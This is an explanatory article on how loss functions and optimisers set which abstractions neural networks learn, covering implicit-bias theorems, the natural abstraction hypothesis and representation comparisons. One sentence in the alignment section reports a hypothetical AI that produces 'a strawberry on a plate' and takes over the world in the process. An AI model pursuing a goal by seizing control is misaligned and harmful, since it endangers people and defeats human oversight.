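# How loss functions and learning algorithms determine which abstractions a neural network learns

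## Losses, optimisers and the question of which abstractions are learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a label or the next word. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss function*, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The *optimiser* is the rule that uses the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to each weight) to change the weights. It is the main part of the learning algorithm, which also includes the choice of starting weights and the order of the examples.

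The network computes intermediate values, called activations, between its input and its output. The vector of activations for an input is the network's *representation* of that input. Researchers look for *abstractions* in these representations and in the network's behaviour on new inputs. An abstraction is a summary of the input that keeps what is useful for prediction and drops the rest. For example, temperature, pressure and volume are an abstraction of a gas because they predict how hard it will push on a piston, and knowing the positions of the individual molecules would barely improve the prediction.

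Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same examples equally well while relying on different abstractions. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A network can then label every photograph correctly using either the animal's shape or the green beneath it. The photographs alone do not determine which it uses, and the loss and the optimiser are two of the main candidates for what does.

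### Why a learner needs a bias

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. A learner without any could not generalise at all. Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that going from past cases to new ones seems possible only if something favours one generalisation over another. KDnuggets' *Is Bias in Machine Learning all Bad?* (2019) reprints the paper's abstract.

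Suppose the inputs have m yes-or-no features and the target is also yes or no. There are 2^m possible inputs, so specifying a target function takes 2^m bits, one per input. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* notes that n training examples fix n of those bits and leave the rest free. With three features, there are eight inputs. If a learner has seen five of them, eight functions still agree with everything it has seen. On any one of the three unseen inputs, four of those functions give "yes" and four give "no", so either answer is right under exactly half of them.

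David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Citing a 1997 paper by Wolpert and William Macready, Raymond (2025) writes in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* that no algorithm does better in expectation than another across all possible learning tasks. The theorem depends on counting every task equally, including the vast majority in which the unseen answers have nothing to do with the seen ones. Real-world tasks are not like that, which is why learning works in practice. The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds from data alone, without assumptions that happen to suit the world.

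A lecture note by Riddle (1999) illustrates the effect of such an assumption with the Candidate-Elimination algorithm, an early method for learning concepts. The algorithm assumes that the target is a conjunction of feature values, such as "red and round". Given a large red ball and a small red ball as positive examples, it can treat size as irrelevant and accept a medium red ball. Without the assumption, Riddle notes, the learner has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen.

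Raymond distinguishes two kinds of inductive bias: representational bias, which fixes the functions that a learner can express, and procedural bias, which fixes how the search moves through them and where it stops. A linear model has a strong representational bias because it can only add up weighted features. The loss function is Raymond's main example of procedural bias, and even a modest change to it can change which prediction is best. Suppose that one input appears three times in the data, with targets 0, 0 and 1. Total squared error is smallest when the model predicts the mean, 1/3, whereas total absolute error is smallest when it predicts the median, 0.

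The optimiser is also a source of inductive bias. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) counts optimisers with momentum, which carry part of each step into the next, among the sources, alongside network designs such as the transformer. It proposes measuring inductive bias as the amount of information needed to pick out the models that generalise well from all those that a given design allows. *Implicit bias* is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the optimiser's path and is not written into the loss.

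### One example, three optimisers

Implicit bias appears already in a model with two weights. The model takes an input x = (x₁, x₂) and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. There is a single training example, the input (1, 2) with target 1, and the loss is the squared error:

L(w) = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero at every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so each of these points is a *global minimiser*, a setting of the weights at which the loss is as low as possible. If r is the current error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 1, the gradient is 2r · (1, 2), so the slope in the second weight is always twice the slope in the first. We can now run three optimisers, each starting with both weights at zero.

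*Gradient descent* changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The second weight therefore always moves twice as far as the first, and the weights stay on the line (c, 2c). With a step size of 0.05, the first step takes the weights to (0.1, 0.2), where the prediction is 0.5, and the second takes them to (0.15, 0.3), where it is 0.75. The error halves at every step, and the weights approach (0.2, 0.4).

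*Sign descent*, a simplified relative of the optimiser Adam, uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount. The weights stay on the line (c, c) and, if the steps shrink during training, settle at (1/3, 1/3).

*Steepest coordinate descent* changes only the weight with the largest slope at each step. Here that is always the second weight, so the first never changes and training ends at (0, 0.5).

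| Optimiser | Final weights | Loss | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Steepest coordinate descent | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three runs use the same data, model, loss and starting point, and all end with zero training loss, but their predictions on the new input (1, 0) are 0.2, 1/3 and 0. Coordinate descent produces an abstraction that ignores the first feature, while sign descent produces one that adds the two features. The starting point also matters. If the weights started at (1, 0), where the loss is already zero, none of the three methods would change them.

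Proofs about optimisers often replace gradient descent with *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps: dw/dt = −∇L(w). In the example its solution is w(t) = 0.2 (1 − e^(−10t)) · (1, 2), which moves smoothly along the same line to the same endpoint. Removing the step size makes theorems easier to prove, but it also leaves out any effects that large steps have in real training.

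Changing the loss can make the solution independent of the optimiser. *Weight decay* is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training. In its simplest form it adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, for some small positive λ. The loss then has a single minimum instead of a line of them, at (1, 2)/(5 + λ), which for λ = 0.1 is about (0.196, 0.392). Given suitable steps, all three optimisers now reach this point and predict about 0.196 on the new input. A second training example whose input is not a multiple of the first would also determine both weights, and the choice between these optimisers would then affect only the speed of training. However, n independent examples leave d − n directions undetermined in a linear model with d weights, and large networks often have far more weights than examples.

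### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Differences between losses and optimisers might matter little outside toy models if the world has a few summaries that any good predictor has to find. John Wentworth has centred a research programme on this idea. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he proposed that the physical world contains low-dimensional summaries that a wide variety of learners, including people, will come to use.

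In the argument for the hypothesis, X is a part of the world, such as a gear, and Y is something far away from it. X influences Y through many noisy variables, and the noise wipes out nearly all the detail, leaving a summary f(X) with far fewer dimensions than X. A gear contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that most physical systems have such summaries, the second is that these summaries are the concepts of everyday human thought and language, and the third, convergence, is that many kinds of mind learn approximately the same ones. He expected the case for convergence to rest largely on theorems, though in 2021 he was not sure what those theorems should be. The forum index *Natural Abstraction* lists posts from December 2023 onwards on one later attempt,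 the mathematics of "natural latents".

In a reply to Wentworth's post, John Maxwell said he liked the research programme but thought the strong form of the hypothesis was pretty much false. He suggested that anyone who studies convergence should look at the inductive biases of both the loss function and the learning algorithm. As an example of how learning algorithms' biases can already differ from people's, he gave smoothness, the tendency of an output to change little when the input changes little. Deep networks, he wrote, seem less biased towards smoothness than human perception is, and this allows adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no relevant difference but the network changes its answer. A theorem about convergence might therefore need preconditions about the loss, the algorithm or both.

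*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, illustrates this kind of smoothness with two curves through the same few points, one gentle and one that swings sharply between them. Both fit the data perfectly, and only an inductive bias favours the gentle one. Maxwell's comment claims that networks have less of this bias than people do, but it offers no measurement to support that empirical claim.

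Maxwell also pictured the loss that shapes abstractions as reconstruction error plus "other stuff". The first term rewards a summary from which the data can be rebuilt, and the second makes the summary useful in some further way. The second term might penalise complexity, such as by limiting the number of dimensions. Or it might reward conditional independence, which is central to Wentworth's account and means that, given the summary, the details of distant parts of the world carry no further information about each other. Maxwell guessed that rewarding conditional independence alone would not produce a compact summary, because it would not penalise using a hundred nearly redundant dimensions where one would do. If he is right, a network needs a suitable loss to represent natural abstractions compactly, even if the world is full of them.

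### Useful or unique

Maxwell proposed splitting the hypothesis in two. The *useful abstraction hypothesis* holds that low-dimensional summaries are good enough for a broad range of predictions, as the success of the sciences suggests. The *unique abstraction hypothesis* adds that each phenomenon has only one natural summary, so every capable learner must arrive at it. He accepted the first but rejected the second, pointing out that people have nearly identical brains, yet languages, cultures and academic fields categorise things differently, and rival scientific schools persist. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a journey by imagining a reference island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took the island for an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes entirely imaginary.

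If the unique version holds, the loss and optimiser can affect how fast a network reaches the right abstraction, or whether it gets there at all, but they cannot lead two successful networks to different abstractions. If only the merely useful version holds, several abstractions of the same thing are adequate, and the loss and optimiser help select among them, as the three optimisers did above.

Wentworth's answer, given to other readers in the same discussion, was that the space of natural abstractions is approximately discrete. There is no other natural concept arbitrarily close to "tree", for example. On this view, people on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but two people cannot have intuitive notions of snow that differ only very slightly. His evidence is that people learn what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the candidate meanings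 were packed closely together. Cultures and individual minds would then differ in which concepts they use from a common set, and that set would depend on the world.

A reader objected with an example from image compression. The 100 colours that best reproduce a picture of a dog change a little if one measures error differently, uses a cruder algorithm, or photographs the dog from another angle, and the reader asked why concepts should not drift in the same way. Wentworth accepted that there would be slight shifts, but compared the situation to a scatter of points that forms six clumps. Clustering algorithms will place the edges of each clump slightly differently, and some will find two or three larger groups instead of six, but the possible answers do not form a continuum from six to one.

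This reply is reasonable, but it concedes more to Maxwell than it may seem to. Six groups and two groups are very different results, and in Wentworth's own example the algorithm determines which is reported. Discreteness limits the options a loss or an optimiser can select, but it doesn't determine which one is selected. Discreteness also doesn't hold everywhere. In the two-weight model the solutions form a continuous line, and the three optimisers stop at different points along it. Wentworth would presumably answer that a single training example is far too little data. In a later discussion he argued that data should outweigh the learner's prior assumptions across an extremely wide range of those assumptions. The real disagreement is about how wide that range is, which only evidence about trained networks can settle.

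The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People care about trees, cars and other people, and rarely about the states of individual atoms. To direct a system towards something people value, developers have to pick out the relevant concept inside it, which is much easier if the system already has that concept. According to the explainer *What are inductive biases*, it would help alignment to know which learning processes favour the patterns found in human thought. Maxwell was hopeful even if useful abstractions are not unique, because a system might hold enough of them to include the human one, and because training on human artefacts such as captioned photographs pushes a network towards the concepts in the captions. A system that shares a human concept could still act harmfully. Wentworth gave the example of a system with a perfect grasp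 of "a strawberry on a plate", which could produce exactly that and take over the world in the process.

### Comparing two representations

To test for convergence, researchers need a way to tell whether two networks have learned the same thing. Comparing outputs is not enough, because the hypothesis concerns internal structure and two systems can make identical predictions by different means. Internal activations are hard to compare directly, because two networks can differ in every activation and still compute the same function. Let h be a network's representation of an input and let the next layer compute Wh, where W is a matrix of weights. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ gives WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. Such a change is a *gauge*, an invertible change of the representation that the next layer can undo so that the outputs stay the same.

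Researchers therefore compare the relations between inputs instead of the raw activations. *Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* (mKNN) is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over inputs. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model A, and N_B(i) the same for model B, then over n inputs

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) takes in all the relative distances at once and gives a score from 0 to 1. In its common linear form, one first shifts each model's representations so that their average is zero. Let K be the table of dot products between every pair of inputs in model A, and M the same table for model B. Then

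CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ²)

Suppose model A represents a cat at (0, 0), a dog at (0, 1), a car at (3, 0) and a truck at (3, 1). Model B is the same network, except that a gauge transformation multiplies the second coordinate by four, which moves the dog to (0, 4) and the truck to (3, 4). The next layer in model B divides that coordinate by four, so the two models give identical outputs on every input.

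In model A the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, at distance 1. In model B it is the car, at distance 3, because the dog is 4 away. The same swap happens for the other three inputs, so with k = 1 the overlap is 0. With k = 2 each input has the same two neighbours in both models, in a different order, so the overlap is 1.

CKA compares the two models' centred dot products. The cat's centred dot products with cat, dog, car and truck are 2.5, 2, −2 and −2.5 in model A, and 6.25, −1.75, 1.75 and −6.25 in model B. Multiplying these two rows entry by entry and adding the results gives 24.25. By symmetry, each of the other three rows gives the same sum, so the total is 97. The squared entries across all four rows sum to 82 for model A and 337 for model B, so CKA is 97/√(82 × 337), or about 0.58.

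Both scores would have been exactly 1 if the gauge had been a rotation or an equal stretch in all directions. An unequal stretch can change them, so a low score between two networks can come from a stretch that has no effect on what either network computes. A loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for model A and model B. The weight decay penalty generally differs between them, because the stretch changes the size of the weights on either side of it.

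## Theorems on which solution an optimiser selects

For a linear model, one can often work out exactly where training ends, which depends on the loss as well as the optimiser. With squared loss, training can stop at finite weights that fit the examples perfectly. Logistic loss, the standard choice for classification, never reaches zero at finite weights. On data that the model can classify perfectly, the weights therefore grow forever and only their direction converges.

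### Squared loss and the shortest solution

Let a linear model predict w·x, the dot product of its weights w with an input x. Its total squared error on examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ has the gradient

∇L(w) = 2 Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each term is a multiple of a training input, so a gradient step only adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the *span* of the data, the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs.

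If the model can fit the data perfectly, the span contains exactly one perfect solution, w*. Any other perfect solution has the form w* + v, and because both make the same predictions on the training inputs, v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. So v is perpendicular to every vector in the span, including w*. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖w* + v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖², where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Therefore w* is the shortest perfect solution. In the two-weight example, it is the point (0.2, 0.4), where gradient descent ended.

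In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the general result that gradient descent, if it fits the data, converges to the perfect solution nearest its starting point. Changing the step size or training on a few examples at a time does not change this solution, and neither does adding momentum if the weights start at zero. Training never changes the component of the starting weights that is orthogonal to the data, so this component still affects the trained model's predictions on new inputs.

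All three optimisers in the two-weight example are forms of *steepest descent*, which at each step picks the change v that minimises ∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖². Using the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) gives gradient descent, the ℓ∞ norm (the size of the largest entry) gives sign descent, and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the entries) gives coordinate descent. In the example, each optimiser ended at the perfect solution that was smallest as measured by its own norm.

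Steepest descent does not always find the solution of smallest norm. Gunasekar and colleagues found a counterexample with only two training examples. The inputs are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0), the targets are 1 and 10, and the norm is ℓ4/3, which lies between ℓ1 and ℓ2. Steepest descent ends at a point that depends on the step size, and even with vanishingly small steps it misses the solution of smallest norm. The proportions in which the two examples contribute to the gradient shift during training, so the path bends. With only one example, the gradient would always lie along the same line and the direction of the step would never change.

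### Logistic loss and the widest margin

Now let each label yᵢ be +1 or −1, and let the model answer with the sign of w·x. The logistic loss is

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ))

The data are *linearly separable* if some weight vector s classifies every example correctly, meaning yᵢ s·xᵢ > 0 for all i. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out what gradient descent does on such data.

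They first proved that the weights grow without limit. The gradient is a sum of the vectors −yᵢxᵢ, each with a positive coefficient. Its dot product with s is therefore a sum of negative numbers, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small enough steps always drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero. The gradient can approach zero only if every yᵢ w·xᵢ goes to infinity. Doubling the weights of a perfect classifier changes none of its answers but makes it more confident, which lowers the loss.

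The direction of the weights still matters, because it alone determines the answers. Write w = g·u, where u has length 1 and g is large. Example i then contributes to the gradient with a coefficient of about exp(−g · yᵢ u·xᵢ), and yᵢ u·xᵢ is the example's distance from the decision boundary. Suppose one example is at distance 1 and another at distance 2. When g = 10 their coefficients are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁰, so the nearer one counts about 22,000 times as much. The gradient soon consists almost entirely of the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors, and so do the accumulated weights. A separator that is a positive combination of its own support vectors satisfies the conditions for the *maximum-margin* separator, whose distance to the nearest example is as large as possible:

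ŵ = the w with smallest ‖w‖² such that yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for all i

The growth is slow because the gradient shrinks exponentially as g grows. In the simplest case dg/dt = e^(−g), which gives g ≈ log t. Soudry and colleagues' full theorem is that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. Dividing by log t shows that the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t for almost all datasets, while the loss falls like 1/t. Between a thousand steps and a million, the loss falls about a thousandfold, but the error in the direction only halves. The decision boundary can therefore keep moving long after the model classifies every training example correctly. Unlike the result for squared loss, this one gives the same final direction from any starting point.

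The proof requires the slope of the loss to have an exponential tail, meaning that it shrinks like e^(−u) as an example's score u = yᵢ w·xᵢ grows. Logistic loss and its multiclass version, cross-entropy, meet this condition. If the slope instead fell like 1/u², an example twice as far from the boundary would always contribute a quarter as much as the nearer one, however large the weights became. Distant examples would therefore keep influencing the boundary, and the limit need not be the maximum-margin separator.

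### Other norms

The pattern that failed for squared loss holds for losses of this type. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, with exponential loss, separable data and bounded step sizes, steepest descent in any norm reaches the largest margin as measured in that norm:

γ = the largest value, over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, of minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ

The main step in the proof shows that the gradient, measured in a suitable norm, is always at least γ times the loss. The loss then falls fast enough, relative to the growth of the weights, to force the margin up to γ. As the weights go to infinity, the effect of the starting point and the early steps becomes negligible. With squared loss, training converges to a finite point, so the early steps still affect the final solution.

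The choice of norm can change a classifier's predictions. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label +1. The weights tend to the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent, (1, 1) under sign descent and (0, 1) under coordinate descent. On the new input (3, −2), these directions give scores of −1, 1 and −2, so the predicted label is +1 only for sign descent.

Even with exponential loss, an optimiser's early steps can affect which solution it selects. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that this sum stays finite, so the early gradients permanently affect the final direction of the weights.

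### Adam

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Without the averaging, only the gradient's sign would remain, which suggests that Adam maximises the ℓ∞ margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved this for two classes in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) extended the result to any number of classes, with cross-entropy loss, in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the gap between Adam's margin and the largest possible margin after t steps shrinks at a rate of about t^(−1/3), far faster than gradient descent's 1/log t.

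Both proofs omit the small constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Zhang and colleagues note that, for this reason, earlier work had proved that Adam with a positive ε ends at the ℓ2 margin. They argue that omitting ε describes practice better, because training usually stops before the gradients become that small. Fan and colleagues' simulations support this argument. With a positive ε, Adam first moved towards the ℓ∞ margin and only later turned towards the ℓ2 margin.

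Adam's implicit bias also depends on batch size, even in a linear model. The two proofs assume that every step uses the whole dataset, whereas *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) analyses Adam with one example per step. For some datasets this version provably maximises the ℓ2 margin, but in general the norm whose margin it maximises depends on the data. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, maximises the ℓ∞ margin at any batch size.

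### Muon and spectral descent

Muon, an optimiser used to train language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. The gradient matrix can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In its ideal form, Muon sets them all to 1, so it moves equally far along strong and weak directions. This is steepest descent in the *spectral norm*, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent, which is ideal Muon without momentum, reaches the maximum spectral-norm margin.

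Computing singular values exactly is expensive, so practical Muon approximates the operation. It divides G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is the *Frobenius norm* (the Euclidean norm of all the entries) and ε is 10⁻⁷ by default. It then applies the following polynomial to the singular values five times in a row:

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that these shortcuts change the limit. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, all the singular values that enter the polynomial are tiny. For tiny s, p(s) is almost exactly 3.4445s, so five applications multiply every singular value by about 485. The step is then proportional to G, as in gradient descent. The paper shows that the remaining differences from gradient descent add up to a finite amount while the weights grow to infinity, so the direction of the weights converges to the one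 that maximises the Frobenius-norm margin, as it does under gradient descent.

They illustrate the choices with a single training example, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Frobenius margin keeps the 2:1 ratio in the weights, while the spectral margin makes the two diagonal entries equal. If ε is zero and the number of iterations stays fixed, practical Muon can fail to reach either solution. For example, one application of a simpler cubic polynomial, (3s − s³)/2, gives a ratio of about 1.57. Wu and colleagues proved that the cubic version recovers the spectral margin if the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of training time.

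The theorem about practical Muon gives no reason to expect large models trained with Muon to resemble those trained with gradient descent. For logistic loss with the default polynomial, it requires a step size of at most 4ε/(485R²), where R is the Frobenius norm of the largest example. If R = 1 and ε has its default value, this limit is below 10⁻⁹. The condition for exponential loss does not involve ε, but it still limits the step size to about 0.001 when R = 1. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. But Muon, like Adam, starts to behave like gradient descent only once the gradient is small compared with ε.

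The main assumptions differ from one result to the next. All the results in this table concern linear classifiers on separable data.

| Optimiser | Proved by | Further assumptions | Margin reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | Soudry and colleagues | Exponential-tailed loss; small fixed steps | ℓ2 |
| Steepest descent in any norm | Gunasekar and colleagues | Exponential loss; bounded steps | That norm's |
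| Adam, two classes | Zhang and colleagues | ε = 0; full batches; shrinking steps; no gradient entry zero at the start | ℓ∞ |
| Adam, many classes | Fan and colleagues | As for two classes, with cross-entropy loss | ℓ∞ |
| Spectral descent | Fan and colleagues | Full batches; shrinking steps; cross-entropy loss | Spectral |
| Practical Muon | Wu and colleagues | ε > 0; fixed number of iterations; very small fixed steps | Frobenius |

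### The penalty hidden in finite steps

The margin theorems describe the end of training. A different kind of theorem describes the path, and it applies to nonlinear networks as well. It begins from the fact that gradient descent does not quite follow gradient flow. In a time h, gradient flow moves the weights from w to

w − h∇L + (h²/2) H∇L + terms of order h³

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. One step of gradient descent with step size h goes to w − h∇L, so it misses by the term in h². Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, asked which other flow would pass through the points that gradient descent visits. Add a correction hf to the flow's velocity. Over a time h it shifts the endpoint by h²f, which cancels the error if f = −½H∇L. Because the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this correction equals −¼∇‖∇L‖². Gradient descent therefore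 stays close to gradient flow on a modified loss:

L̃(w) = L(w) + (h/4) ‖∇L(w)‖²

Barrett and Dherin write the coefficient as hm/4, where m is the number of weights, but they multiply it by the average squared gradient entry instead of the sum. The m cancels, leaving h/4 times the sum.

To check this with a single weight, let L(w) = w²/2, starting at w = 1 with a step size of 0.1. One step of gradient descent gives 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow on L reaches 0.9048 and flow on the modified loss reaches 0.9003, so the correction removes over 90% of the discrepancy. Measuring this effect in a network requires the same comparison, as *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The reference has to be an accurate solution of the gradient flow, because a full-batch step equals −h∇L by definition and the difference between them is always zero.

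The extra term penalises steep regions, but it is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minimisers as the original. The term changes the path training takes, and therefore which minimiser it reaches. Barrett and Dherin demonstrate this with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx for an input x. Every point on the curve ab = y/x fits a single training example (x, y) perfectly. Larger steps led to points on the curve with smaller a² + b², where the loss surface is flatter.

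### Small batches

In practice, training usually uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the corresponding penalty. Suppose one pass through the data consists of m batches with losses L₁ to Lₘ, whose average is L. Expanding the m steps to second order gives

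w₀ − mh∇L + h² Σ Hⱼ∇Lₖ

where the sum covers all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. The last term appears because each step changes the weights at which later batches compute their gradients.

Now average over all orders of the batches. Each pair occurs in either order half the time, so the sum becomes (m²/2)H∇L − ½ Σₖ Hₖ∇Lₖ. Gradient flow on L for a time mh also produces the part with m²/2. The leftover part is −(h²/4) times the gradient of Σₖ‖∇Lₖ‖², and dividing by the elapsed time mh gives the modified loss:

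L̃(w) = L(w) + (h/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖²

So the penalty is h/4 times the average squared norm of a batch gradient. For randomly drawn batches of B examples out of N, its expected value splits into two parts:

(h/4) ‖∇L‖² + (h/4B) · (N − B)/(N − 1) · Γ

Here Γ is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the mean gradient. SGD thus behaves as if the loss penalised disagreement between examples' gradients as well as steepness. When the disagreement term dominates and the dataset is large, doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves the total penalty roughly unchanged. Some proofs use this penalty to show that separately trained networks come to share a representation.

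Smith and colleagues tested the result in 2021 by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly. They trained a Wide-ResNet to classify CIFAR-10 images, using a step size too small for the hidden penalty to have much effect. The explicit penalty raised test accuracy, most with a coefficient of 2⁻⁶/4. Without it, the best step size h was 2⁻⁶, so the best coefficient matches the theory's h/4. In another experiment they split each update into 16 smaller ones on the same batch, which should shrink the hidden penalty without removing the randomness. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, which is evidence that the benefit came from the finite steps and not from noise alone.

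*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) refines this earlier work by deriving a modified loss for several consecutive steps in a given order. This loss has an additional term that can align batch gradients with those at the start of the sequence. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to Adam and the related optimiser RMSProp.

### Where the approximation fails

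Smith and colleagues' derivation describes the average over many orderings of the batches, and a single run can deviate from it. It also assumes that each pass uses every example once and that mh is small, which they call an extreme approximation. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 50,000 training images in batches of 32 give about 1,560 steps per pass, so with a step size of 2⁻⁶, mh is about 24. This value does not by itself refute the analysis, because the analysis needs mh multiplied by the curvature of the loss to be small. But the proof does not guarantee the good match they observed in experiments between the best coefficient and the best step size.

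Large steps cause a more basic failure. Take L(w) = λw²/2, a valley with curvature λ. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − hλ. If hλ is between 1 and 2, this factor is negative, so w jumps from one side of the valley to the other while it shrinks. Above 2 the jumps grow. A smooth flow along a line cannot jump over the minimum, so no modified loss can reproduce this behaviour. With hλ = 1.9, gradient descent takes w to −0.9w, whereas the modified loss above predicts about 0.02w. Adding higher-order corrections does not help. A flow that matched the steps would have to shrink w at a rate proportional to

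−log(1 − hλ) = hλ + (hλ)²/2 + (hλ)³/3 + …

The first two terms correspond to the original loss and the gradient-norm penalty, and the series diverges once hλ exceeds 1.

Networks can train in this regime. At the *edge of stability*, the largest curvature along the path stays close to 2/h, and the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction without diverging. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not capture these oscillations, and they leave open how much the oscillations contribute to the success of SGD. They cite Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020), who argued that wide networks with squared loss reach their best test accuracy at step sizes close to divergence.

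The maximum-margin result depends less on step size. According to Fan and colleagues, later work extends it to large steps, with the same 1/log t rate. This is plausibly because the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks as the loss does, so a step size that is too large early in training can become stable later.

### From margins to internal representations

Beyond linear models, the theorems mainly cover *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. One example is a network without constant offsets that uses the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent on a homogeneous network converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the maximum ℓ2 margin. This result is weaker than the one for linear models, because a point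 can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin. Wu and colleagues cite Gronich and Vardi (2026), who extend this kind of result to Muon with exact singular values. All these results apply to classifiers that keep training after they fit their training data perfectly. Large language models usually stop training with a loss well above zero, so the results don't cover them.

Even with the same loss and optimiser, the network's design can change which function is selected. For the earlier training example (1, 2) with target 1, each weight can be written as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient flow run on u₁ and u₂, starting both at 0.1. By the chain rule, each w then changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so the weight that gets ahead grows even faster. Training ends near w = (0.07, 0.47), where the model almost ignores the first feature. This is much closer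 to coordinate descent's (0, 0.5) than to gradient descent's usual (0.2, 0.4). *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) analyses deeper versions of this model. In these, gradient descent on the factors acts on their product approximately as *mirror descent*, which takes its gradient steps on a transformed copy of the weights.

Gunasekar and colleagues discuss a similar bias in models whose weight matrix W is a product UVᵀ, which amount to two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent on U and V often favours a W with a small sum of singular values, which tends to leave only a few directions in use. A W with few directions compresses its input into a few numbers, which is closer to an abstraction than a margin is. But the proofs need strong conditions. For squared loss, the bias is exact only in the limit as the step size and starting weights approach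 zero. For exponential loss, they had to assume that both the factors and the gradients settle into fixed directions.

Most of the margin theorems assume a fixed representation. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, for instance, each input is already a fixed vector of features, and training adjusts only the classifier on top. The theorem therefore describes how the classifier weighs existing features, but not how a network forms them.

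When training does change the inner layers, the final function still doesn't determine the gauge. In Barrett and Dherin's model, (a, b) = (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both predict x, but their internal activations are x and 4x. The preference for small a² + b² selects (1, 1) over (4, 0.25). In a larger network, a preference for small Euclidean norm can also limit how far a layer stretches its activations, but it leaves their rotation free, because a rotation doesn't change the norm of the weights before or after it.

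Experiments also show effects on the inner layers that theorems about the final ℓ∞ margin do not predict. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes through the data and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different times. In sufficiently wide convolutional networks trained with Adam, once the network fitted its training data perfectly, the first layer's representation was more similar to that of the untrained network than to the one it had at its best point before the perfect fit. Sharon and Dar did not see this with SGD or in vision transformers, and they found that it depended on Adam's rescaling of the gradients.

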